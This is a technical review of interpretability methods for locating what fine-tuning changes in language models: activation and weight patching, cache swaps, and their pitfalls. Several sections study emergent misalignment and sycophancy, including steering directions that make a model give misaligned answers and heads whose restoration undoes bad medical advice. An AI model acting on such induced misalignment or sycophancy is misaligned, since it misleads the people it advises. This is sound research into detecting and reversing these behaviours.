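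Nadaf also found the reverse pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the original model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the same speaker as cautious, then extracted a small set of directions from the difference. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4% at the highest strength that left the text coherent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing them from a fine-tuned model as it wrote eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. So adding a small set of directions can make the original model misaligned, even though the direction in the medical experiment could not.

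The experimenter's explanation is that LoRA freezes the original weights, so the safe behaviour is still present and only a small intervention is needed to restore it. This is hard to reconcile with how LoRA works. Merging the learned addition into the original weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, yet the merged model no longer has separate frozen weights. A small weight change might still be easier to undo than a large one, but that would also apply to a small change made by full fine-tuning.

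Further evidence for the explanation came from training a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on both models at once. It found no usable feature that belonged only to the bad model. Wang and colleagues' result suggests why such a search might miss the mechanism. Their toxic persona feature came from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data, and it became more active after fine-tuning. A feature like that exists in both models, so it would not show up as exclusive to either.

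### When the score and the answers disagree

Adding the direction to the base model cut the average margin in favour of the safe option on the multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size cut it only to 19.9. The effect was much weaker on written answers, where the same injection left nine of the 15 safe and made only two unsafe.

A margin near zero means that, on average, the model no longer favours the safe option but doesn't favour the unsafe one either. The multiple-choice format also supplies the bad answer. In a free-form response, the model has to produce the bad advice itself and keep to it over many tokens, and a shift that only removes its average preference for the safe option may not be enough for that.

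The score was also misleading about repairs. The instruction to be cautious scored slightly higher than the three safe examples (12.7 logits against 11.7), although the examples led to more than twice as many safe answers. Restoring the 17 heads brought the margin to only 14.2, little more than half of the base model's 25.6, although the written answers were nearly as safe as the base model's. The search used multiple-choice scores to choose the heads, so it may have missed units that matter more for written advice.

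### The most-changed units were not the most important

In the medical experiment, looking for the largest weight changes did not help locate the bad behaviour. The rank correlation between how much the adapter had changed a unit and how much the unit affected behaviour was −0.167, so the most-changed units were, if anything, slightly less important.

This also casts doubt on the first step of the search, which discarded the 808 of 1,008 units that the adapter had changed least. If weight change is a poor guide to importance, some of the discarded units could have mattered. If the correlation covers only the 200 remaining units, the restricted range could have hidden a relationship between weight change and importance that exists across the whole model.

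The missing correlation may have a simpler explanation. The experimenter describes the adapters as changing only the output matrices of MLPs. If so, training left the weights of all 17 heads untouched, and their outputs changed only because their inputs did. It would then be odd for any heads to appear on a list of the 200 most-changed units, unless the adapters altered so few MLPs that unchanged units filled the rest of the list. The write-up doesn't resolve this.

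Vetter and colleagues found something similar for activations. The features whose activity changed most after fine-tuning were not the ones that caused the most misalignment when the researchers strengthened them. Most of the features ranked near the top by change concerned things like conversation structure, so the size of the change was useful for listing candidates but poor for choosing among them.

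### What the two experiments have in common

| | Haseeb and Tahir | Medical-advice experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Fine-tunes | Three, in different domains | One per base model, both medical |
| Units considered | Heads below layer 23 | Heads and MLP slices |
| Basis for selection | Shift along an internal direction | Multiple-choice score |
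| Units restored | 5 | 17 (Qwen), 14 (Llama) |
| Test of written answers | 9 general prompts, 16 answers each | 36 or 30 medical questions |
| Random heads in that test | Ten sets per model | None |

Both experiments found that a small set of heads can undo much of the trained misbehaviour, and in the two Qwen models those heads are in the middle of the network. The selected heads lie roughly 47% to 61% of the way up one model and 43% to 68% of the way up the other. These ranges agree partly because Haseeb and Tahir did not consider any head from layer 23 upward.

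The medical model responded least to five heads in the first experiment and needed more heads in the second. Bad medical advice may depend on more heads than bad financial or sports advice does. But the experiments tested different behaviours in models of different sizes, and each trained a given model on a given dataset only once, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Neither experiment shows that these heads alone can make a well-behaved model misbehave. Haseeb and Tahir patched fine-tuned heads into the base model, but they measured only the shift along the internal direction and did not generate text with the patched model. The medical experiment did not include this patch. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, got misaligned answers from a base model by giving it a fine-tuned model's keys and values for every token, but this replaces far more than a few heads.

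Neither experiment tested what L21H1 or any of the 17 heads does in the original model, so it is also unclear whether training strengthened an existing function or created a new one. The experiments show only that restoring these heads' original outputs reduces the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour.

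## Did training change the head, or what the head reads?

In the medical-advice experiment, restoring 17 heads made a model's answers safe again, but the adapters may not have changed those heads' weights. An activation patch can't show whether they did, because it copies the combined effect of any changes to a head's weights and its input. Looking for the heads whose weights changed most doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the adapter's change was a poor guide to importance in the same experiment.

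### Splitting the change in a head's output

Let $f(W, x)$ be the output of a head with weights $W$ when it reads input $x$, where $x$ is the residual stream at every token available to the head. With superscripts B for the base model and F for the fine-tuned one, the change in output has three parts:

$$f(W^F,x^F)-f(W^B,x^B)=\underbrace{f(W^F,x^B)-f(W^B,x^B)}_{\text{new weights, old input}}+\underbrace{f(W^B,x^F)-f(W^B,x^B)}_{\text{old weights, new input}}+I$$

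The interaction $I$ is whatever the two separate changes leave unexplained.

Suppose a hypothetical head can read only two tokens. Its attention score is $qk$ for the right token and zero for the wrong one, so the softmax gives the right token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-qk})$, the sigmoid of $qk$. Suppose also that $q$ depends only on the head's own weights, that $k$ depends only on how strongly earlier layers have marked the right token, and that training doubles both from 1 to 2.

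| Attention to the right token | Old input ($k=1$) | New input ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights ($q=1$) | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| New weights ($q=2$) | 0.881 | 0.982 |

Either change alone adds 0.150 to the attention weight. Before rounding, the two separate gains sum to 0.299, but the joint gain is only 0.251, so the interaction is −0.049. An attention weight cannot exceed 1, and either change alone covers more than half the distance from the starting weight to 1.

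How the 0.251 divides between the head and the earlier layers depends on which we change first. If we change the head's weights first, we attribute 0.150 to them and 0.101 to its input. If we change the input first, the shares are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives 0.125 each, but the choice to average is only a convention.

Even the sign of the interaction depends on what we measure. The raw score $qk$ rises from 1 to 2 with either change and to 4 with both. The joint gain of 3 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2, so the interaction is +1. The two changes therefore appear to reinforce each other if we measure scores, but to overlap if we measure attention weights.

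Studies that attribute a change to fine-tuning have to decide where to count the interaction. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) run the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, subtract what the base model's layer would have added given the same input. They attribute the remainder to fine-tuning. It contains the weight part and the whole interaction, so in the example it would be 0.101, whereas copying the new weights into the base model would give 0.150. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) likewise defines the effect of fine-tuning an MLP as the difference between the new and old outputs at a fixed input. The remainder does influence behaviour, since the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24% when Nuti and colleagues scaled the remainder up by 25% in Llama 2 13B.

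The problem is worst for heads near the output, such as the Value Fetchers in the box task. A Value Fetcher in layer 21 reads the combined output of more than 600 earlier heads and about 20 MLPs, and full fine-tuning could have changed all of them. Patching the Value Fetchers' outputs closed the whole gap between the models. Copying only the Value Fetchers' weights into Llama-7B would show how much of that gain remains when they receive Llama-7B's own position signal.

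### Swapping early and late layers

An experiment on large blocks of layers suggests that interactions can be big in real models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut Llama-3.1-8B and seven models fine-tuned from it at layer 19 of 32, then joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. He compared the models at the first token where the base and fine-tuned versions, continuing the same text, preferred different words. The readout $Y$ is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. With $U$ for the state that the early layers produce and $L$ for the late layers, the interaction is

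$$C=\big[Y(U_F,L_F)-Y(U_F,L_B)\big]-\big[Y(U_B,L_F)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big]$$

If $C$ is near zero, the new late layers have about the same effect whichever model supplies their input. This was true of OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers shifted the readout by 3.43 logits when their input came from the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when it came from OpenMath2's own.

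General assistant models behaved differently. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, $C$ was 0.46 for the SFT checkpoint of Tulu-3-8B, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 for the final model. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned models' late layers added 2.44 logits when they received their own model's states but only 0.76 when they received the base model's, so about 70% of their effect depended on changes in earlier layers.

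Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes this, so Zhou also trained pairs of LoRA models on identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair got the request in ordinary words, and the other got an invented code such as "DAX". Learning the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the shift was positive in all six comparisons between training runs. Presumably the early layers had to change to represent each code's meaning before the late layers could use it. So two models can learn to produce the same text while dividing the computation between layers quite differently.

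These effects vary a lot in size. The three shifts in Qwen ranged from 3.05 to 9.50 logits, and two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction overall. The readout also favours tokens where the two models clearly disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction in the five released pairs was 56% as large. Since each block contains hundreds of heads along with the MLPs, the experiment can't show whether any particular head changed.

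### Weight Patching

One can test individual components by copying their weights instead of their activations. In the sycophancy study, Gupta and colleagues restored the base weights of six heads and found that this hardly reduced caving. Sun and colleagues do the reverse with Weight Patching, copying one component's fine-tuned weights into the base model and then running the model normally.

For a head, they replace the query and output matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_O$, but not the key and value matrices, which several heads share in many models. For a neuron in an MLP, they replace all its weights: the two sets that determine how active it is and the set that determines what it writes.

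They applied the method mainly to three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The behaviours were six formatting instructions, such as writing entirely in capitals or without commas. Since a formatted answer has no single right token, they measured progress towards an internal direction, which they call the anchor:

1. Run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction. At each layer, average the difference between the two residual streams at a fixed token.
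2. Add each layer's average difference to the base model, and keep the layer where this restores the most instruction following. This was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the middle one and 27 of 40 in the largest.
3. Use the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the chosen direction $v$ as the readout, $F_a$.

The score for a component $c$ is then a recovery ratio, averaged over prompts:

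$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F_a(M_{\text{base}}\text{ with new weights in }c,\;x)-F_a(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F_a(M_{\text{ft}},x)-F_a(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

The corresponding activation score, $E_a(c)$, is computed by patching in the component's activation from the fine-tuned model and leaving all weights unchanged. When only one component changes, it still receives the base model's input, so $E_w$ measures the effect of the new weights on the old input, while $E_a$ measures the effect of the complete change in output. A head with a high $E_a$ and a low $E_w$ may therefore be relaying a change from upstream. It could also have changed mainly in its keys and values, which $E_w$ leaves out, or have new weights that only have an effect with the new input.

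### Estimating the effect of a weight change

Testing every neuron this way is slow. For the 13-billion-parameter model it took about 1.77 million seconds, or 20 days, on three consumer graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a first-order approximation, the weight version of attribution patching:

$$F_a(M_{\text{base}}\text{ with new weights in }c,\;x)-F_a(M_{\text{base}},x)\approx\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F_a(M_{\text{base}},x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

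Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ from training, and the derivative measures how sensitive the readout is to that weight in the base model. A weight that changed a lot but hardly affects the readout contributes almost nothing to the sum.

The approximation took 28 seconds for the same neurons. Averaged over the six instructions, the exact and approximate methods shared 66% to 68% of their top 20 heads. For the top 1,000 neurons, the agreement was 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. The approximation is accurate enough to shortlist candidates, but about half of the largest model's list would change under exact testing. The neuron results in the next part depend mostly on the approximation.

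### A hierarchy for following instructions

For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching gave high scores to middle-layer heads and nearby neurons, while Weight Patching gave high scores mostly to early-layer neurons. Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons create the signal that an instruction is in force, middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

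Tests that removed or copied components gave some support to this account. Removing a few of the middle heads badly damaged instruction following in the tuned model, but copying the same heads into the base model restored only a little of it. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and copying them into the base model restored much more of the behaviour. One would expect these results if the heads relay a signal that they cannot create.

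The researchers also traced backwards from the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. For each head, they listed the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported what the head needed, and compared this list with the neurons that Weight Patching had found directly. The overlap averaged 35% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 34% in the 8-billion and 37% in the 13-billion. It was 78% for the best-matching head on the capitals task in the smallest model.

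This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Both scores multiply a neuron's weight change by a gradient of the same anchor measure, so a neuron that ranks highly on one list will tend to rank highly on the other. The comparison also lacks a baseline for randomly chosen heads, which would have shown how much overlap the method alone produces.

The experimental design also partly explains the contrast between heads and neurons. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but left out a head's keys and values, so a head would score too low if training had changed what it reads from earlier tokens. Some of their tests also restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, which contain different numbers of weights. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 5% of the heads is about 34 heads, whose query and output matrices hold 26 million weights, while 5% of the neurons hold about 106 million.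 Instruction tuning also changed MLP weights more than attention weights on average. It still seems likely that many important heads pass on changes from upstream, since restoring those heads had so little effect, but the experiments probably understate how much training changed the heads themselves.

### Weights that have to change together

Copying one component at a time can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose training makes an early neuron write a new signal with strength $a$ and a later head read it with strength $b$, so that the effect on the readout is $ab$. Both strengths start at 0 and end at 1, so the complete change adds 1 to the readout. Copying only the neuron or only the head adds nothing, because the other strength is still 0. The first-order approximation also misses this change, because both derivatives of $ab$ are zero at the starting point.

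Sun and colleagues saw hints of such dependence. Removing a fairly small set of early neurons made instruction following collapse abruptly, although no single neuron in the set accounted for the behaviour. The effects of removing later neurons were more additive. Ranking components individually may therefore be most reliable for the last stage of the hierarchy and least reliable for the first, which the method was designed to find.

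One partial remedy is to copy more of each head. When Dahiya and Blondin moved a mature head into an earlier checkpoint of the same model, they transferred its queries, keys, values, output matrix and biases. They interpreted the partial recovery as evidence that what the head had learned was partly sufficient, not that one head had rebuilt the whole mature computation. A larger remedy is to copy groups of components, but the number of possible groups grows too fast to test them all.

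### Using the new weights at only a few tokens

Changing the weights at only some tokens also leaves the input intact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on facts about films, such as which two actors starred together, and then switched between the original and fine-tuned weights as each model processed a sentence.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. The fine-tuned weights could store the fact at the name, where the original weights could retrieve it later, or they could retrieve the fact at the last token from a name that the original weights had processed. The second method worked much better in Gemma and Llama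 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

For the late lookup in Gemma and Llama, the important changes were in the output projections of the attention layers and in the MLPs, mostly in the last quarter of the network. This held when the rest of the attention weights came from a model trained on the same kind of sentence but not on the relevant fact. Nief and colleagues had not expected the output projections to matter so much. Training seems to have changed what these attention layers write, not only what they read. Patching a head's output before the projection would miss this kind of change.

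### Swapping the keys and values

When a model generates a new token, earlier tokens can influence it only through their keys and values, which the model stores in its KV cache. Loos and Eberle use this to test whether a fine-tuned behaviour comes from how the model processed the earlier text or from how it computes the next token. They give the base model the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and vice versa. The recipient keeps its own weights and computes its own queries.

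They used LoRA to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each. Four tasks were response conventions, such as always answering in German. Four were dispositions (sycophancy and three kinds of emergent misalignment). The other four were capabilities, such as turning shipping records into JSON in a house style that the prompt does not explain. The researchers swapped the cache covering either the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and the answer while the model was writing it. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 answers per prompt.

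| Behaviour | Fine-tuned cache in base model | Base cache in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Writing in lower case | Mostly appears, but levels off at about 48% on Qwen2.5 | Mostly disappears, only partly on Qwen2.5 |
| Reasoning in steps when told not to | Mostly appears | Disappears on the Qwen models, remains on Llama |
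| Misalignment and sycophancy | Partly or mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| JSON extraction, parsing commands | Does not appear | Mostly remains until the swap includes the answer |
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | Partly appears | Mostly remains |

With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model therefore showed the trained conventions and dispositions, but not most of the capabilities. For example, Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and answer. One likely reason for the difference is that the cache can trigger something the base model can already do, such as write German, but not something it never learned, such as the house style for shipping records.

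The exception for parsing is partly an artefact. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned parsers' whole cache with the base model's, 17% to 41% of the answers turned into endless repetition. The parsers may have failed because combining the two models disrupted generation, not because the base model's cache was inadequate for parsing.

### A few tokens carry most of the change

Swapping the cache for the whole prompt often changed dispositions much more than swapping the cache for all but the last token. Loos and Eberle therefore extended the swap one token at a time and measured how close the recipient's predictions came to those of each model. Most of the shift happened at a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, while the user's words usually had little effect. The important tokens were the same in every training example, so training could have made them a fixed place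 for the model to store an instruction that it reads later.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 by swapping the residual stream between models at chosen tokens. On one measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the SFT model −0.50. Patching the SFT model's states into the base model at the text's tokens left the base model's score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tested. Patching them in at the tokens after the text lowered the score to −0.50 at layer 12, so the difference between the two models arose in processing those later tokens.

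This matters for studies of heads, because a head at the last token can change its output sharply when only a few of the tokens it reads have changed. But the donor computes its cached keys and values with its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a cache swap also transfers the effects of any changes to those matrices. A successful transfer therefore shows that the recipient can produce the behaviour with its old queries, output projections and MLPs at the tokens it processes itself, but not that the heads' weights are unchanged.

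### The training recipe can change the answer

The main experiments used LoRA with a low learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Loos and Eberle tested other rates with German on Qwen2.5, swapping the cache for all but the last prompt token.

| Training | Fine-tuned model answers in German despite the base cache |
|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate up to $10^{-5}$ | About 0% |
| LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 64% |
| LoRA, $2\times10^{-4}$ | 86% |
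| Full fine-tuning, $10^{-6}$ | About 0% |
| Full fine-tuning, $10^{-5}$ | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 97% |

At the higher rates, the fine-tuned model no longer needed its own cache to answer in German, because it had also learned to produce German while writing. The LoRA caches could still make the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every rate in this range, so either the cache or the change in writing was enough to produce the behaviour. After full fine-tuning at $3\times10^{-5}$, the model almost always answered in German, but its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time.

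Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher, so much of the apparent difference between the two methods may come from the effective size of the updates. Higher rates did not help capabilities transfer. Even at $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned cache did not enable the base model to extract the JSON records or parse commands. For German, though, the training recipe determined whether the change lay in the stored context or in the writing process, even when the model, data and learned behaviour were the same.

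### Separating the causes for a set of heads

Activation patching, weight copying and cache swapping each give part of the answer, and a study could combine them on one set of heads with one readout. It would first run both models on the same text and save the residual stream entering each chosen head's layer. It could then compute each head's output with either model's weights on either model's input, and insert those outputs into a normal run.

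| Test | Into the base model | Into the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patch | New weights, new input | Old weights, old input |
| Weight copy | New weights, live input | Old weights, live input |
| Patch with inputs held at base values | New weights, old input | New weights, old input |
| Relay patch | Old weights, new input | Old weights, new input |

"Live" input means whatever reaches the head during the patched run. Copying the fine-tuned weights into a single head of the base model gives exactly the same head output with live input as with input held at its base value, because nothing before the head has changed. With heads in several layers, the two results differ because live input lets a later head respond to the new outputs of an earlier one, which held input prevents. The difference measures how much the chosen heads' changes affect the result through one another.

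Suppose that three heads gave these invented recoveries in the base model:

| Head | New weights, old input | Old weights, new input | Both new | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.43 | Training changed the head |
| B | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 | The head relays an earlier change |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.45 | The head needs both changes |

An ordinary activation patch would give only the "both new" column, where the three heads look almost the same. For head B, the researcher would then test earlier heads and MLPs until one had a large effect through its own weights. It would also help to replace B's input separately at the current token, which determines its query, and at earlier tokens, which determine its keys and values. This would use B's old key and value matrices, whereas a cache swap would bring in keys and values computed with the new ones.

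The reverse tests show what the trained behaviour depends on. If giving head A its old weights removes the behaviour from the fine-tuned model, the new weights are necessary for it in that model. If the behaviour survives, another route may be producing it, as in the German models trained at high learning rates. When both tests matter, the researcher should report the interaction on the same readout rather than divide the credit into percentages that sum to 100.

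Parts of this design already exist. Sun and colleagues compared activation patches with weight copies in the base model, and Zhou ran all four combinations of weights and input for blocks of layers. Applying the design to individual heads would take up to eight patched runs per head for each text, or up to about 8,000 per text for a model with 1,000 heads, so researchers would need to shortlist heads. They would also have to decide how to handle keys and values that several heads share. A model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters only on its MLPs can be used to check the code. Its heads all have their old weights, so a patch that gives a base-model head its new weights with the old input must have no effect.

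## When does a patching result mislead?

### Can the recipient read the donor's vectors?

Copying a head's output from one model into another assumes that a given direction in the residual stream means the same thing in both, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Suppose we multiply every vector in a model's residual stream by the same rotation matrix $R$ and adjust all the weights that read from or write to the stream to compensate. If the model normalises vectors only by their length, as Llama does, the rotated version gives exactly the same answers as the original. But a head that used to write $a$ now writes $aR$, which the original model's later layers would treat as something unrelated. A patch between the two models would therefore fail, even though their heads do identical jobs.

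The same problem can arise inside a head. If training multiplied the value vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and the output projection by its inverse, the head would write what it wrote before, because

$$(zA)(A^{-1}W_O) = zW_O$$

Patching $z$ would then insert $zA$ into a base head that still uses $W_O$. Patching the projected contribution avoids this, but it still requires the two residual streams to match.

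Light fine-tuning probably doesn't cause either problem. It starts from the base model's directions, and a rotated model has the same loss as the original, so training doesn't favour rotation. LoRA should stay especially close to the base model. In one RL comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning. LoRA also left the embedding and output layers, which translate between tokens and vectors, unchanged, while full fine-tuning changed both. But full fine-tuning can be light too. No weight in either run moved by even 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights. Long training on a lot of new data is riskier, because small changes add up and later layers can adapt to them.

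A successful transfer is good evidence that the two models are compatible. In the box task, for example, Llama-7B could use head outputs even from FLoat-7B, a full fine-tune. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports that matching heads by index works well even between models fine-tuned on different datasets. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model reached 91% to 94% of its fine-tuned version's performance when given that version's activations along just 16 directions at one layer.

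A failed transfer is harder to interpret, since either the patched activations don't carry the behaviour or the recipient can't use them. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports a case where a second patch shows which explanation is right. Patching only the activations' coordinates in certain "Fourier planes" raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while patching along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. The base model could evidently use the donor's activations, so the first patch must have failed because those coordinates didn't carry the gain.

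Researchers can also check compatibility before patching by comparing the two models' predictions on unrelated text. This is more informative than patching a model with its own activations, which tests the code but not compatibility, because donor and recipient are the same model. In the medical-advice experiment, the base and fine-tuned models chose the same most likely token 83% of the time on non-medical questions. This suggests that training left much of the general behaviour unchanged, but the rotated model above would score 100% on this test and still be incompatible.

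The best check is to measure drift in the activations. The researcher runs both models on unrelated text and compares their residual streams at each layer, then fits a linear map from the donor's activations to the recipient's and tests it on new text. If the mapped activations match the recipient's much better than the raw ones do, the two models use different directions, and the researcher should apply the map before patching.

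Gupta and Gupta made a narrower measurement of this kind. They estimated the direction for following the prompt separately in their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and in four trained versions, and the cosine similarities were between 0.915 and 0.984. These similarities are reassuring, but they cover only one direction at one layer.

### When other components compensate

Removing a head can have little effect because later parts of the network make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost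 logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is

$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

The amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

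Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size most, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value. Path patching also helps, because it limits which later components receive the change. Cross-model patching replaces a head's output with a realistic one, so it should change the size less than zero ablation does, but later heads can still respond.

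Compensation also happens when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal grows when the earlier layer writes more strongly. So if training strengthened a head's output, the next layer may cancel some of the increase after a patch. A readout immediately after the patched head could overstate its effect on the answer, so it is safer to measure several layers later or at the output.

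### Two heads that hide each other

Redundancy is a particular problem for studies that rank heads by patching them one at a time. The table gives recovery for the two cases used earlier to explain why the patching directions can disagree. In the first, either of two changed heads, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour; in the second, the behaviour needs both.

| Heads patched | Either is enough: into base | Either is enough: into fine-tuned | Both needed: into base | Both needed: into fine-tuned |
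|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking heads by patching them one at a time can miss two heads that together produce the whole behaviour. If either head is enough to produce it, patching base outputs into the fine-tuned model gives both heads a score of zero, because the unpatched head still produces the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both heads, patching fine-tuned outputs into the base model also gives both a score of zero, because the other head still has its base output.

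Ranking heads by patching in both directions finds heads A and B whether the behaviour needs both to change or only one. It can still miss heads when the behaviour appears if A and B have both changed, or if C and D have. Patching any one of the four into the base model has no effect because the other head in its pair is unchanged. Reverting any one of them in the fine-tuned model also has no effect because the other pair still produces the behaviour, so all four heads score zero in both directions.

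Testing pairs of heads would solve this case, but 1,000 heads make 499,500 pairs. A shortlist of 50 makes only 1,225, though it can't come from single-head scores alone. It could include heads found by a circuit search or a trained mask. Another option is to hold the heads already found at their base values and rank the rest again. A backup head that had no effect in the first ranking may then have a large one.

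Backup heads also make it harder to tell whether fine-tuning has created a new head. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers read in the naming task, the backups began to copy names too. They could already copy names and were only missing the right input. If such a head became active after fine-tuning, that alone wouldn't show that training had changed its weights.

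### Important for one task, or for many?

Finding the same heads in two models, or for two behaviours, may only mean that many tasks depend on those heads. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, tested eight tasks that required extracting facts from companies' annual filings. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the top heads for one task lowered accuracy broadly across the other tasks.

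Yet these heads passed the usual control, since restoring their outputs recovered a large part of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads or other heads in the same layers did not. A random-head control can show that the chosen heads matter, but not that they matter for one task in particular. All eight tasks involve retrieval, so it is unsurprising that they share some heads. Some tasks were also more fragile than others, and the fragile ones were partly the same across models, so a large drop on a fragile task is weak evidence that the removed heads specialise in it.

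Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared tasks with less in common, including addition, Boolean logic and the naming task. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove another task's circuit. Across five models, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, removing the circuit still did much more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

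The circuits included whole MLPs as well as heads, which explains much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the three heads attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token. The overlap is therefore a weaker warning for studies that patch only heads.

A matched control task can help show whether the patched heads carry the trained behaviour or something more general. It should use the same format and kind of answer as the main task but not require the trained behaviour. Gupta and Gupta used a recall task as the control for prompt-following, and the two tasks shared none of the top eight heads. In a cross-model study, one would patch the chosen heads between the same two models on both tasks. If the patch changes results on the control task just as much, the heads carry something more general.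 This may have been the case in the medical-advice experiment, where restoring the chosen heads also raised the margin on school science questions.

The control should cover more than one number of heads. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studied whether vision-language models use the same heads to read text in images and to retrieve information. In Qwen3-VL, removing the top 20 text-reading heads left retrieval unchanged, but removing 27 of the 448 heads produced effects across tasks. For example, removing the retrieval heads raised the text-reading error from 0.012 to 0.166.

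Researchers can also mistake two mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples from two tasks that a model handles differently and ran standard search methods on the mixture. The methods returned a single circuit that could reproduce the model's behaviour well even though it combined both mechanisms. The paper proposes grouping examples by which components matter for each, then searching within each group. Fine-tuning might also improve two kinds of prompt through different heads, so a cross-model study could group prompts by their patching scores and analyse each group separately.

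### How the measurement changes the result

Cross-model patching needs no corrupted prompt, but studies often use one to find the circuit whose heads they later patch. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the type of corruption matters in GPT-2 small's naming circuit. They either swapped a name in the prompt or added random noise to the name's embedding, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

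| Corruption and metric | Name movers found (of 3) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, probability | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped name, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No combination found more than one of the three name movers. Noise also made an early head look harmful when it normally helps with the task. This probably happened because the noise pushed the model into states that real text never produces. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words instead of adding noise.

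Li and Subramani later found even larger differences between methods, and the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. On an overlap scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), circuits that two methods found for the same task scored only 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks scored 0.56.

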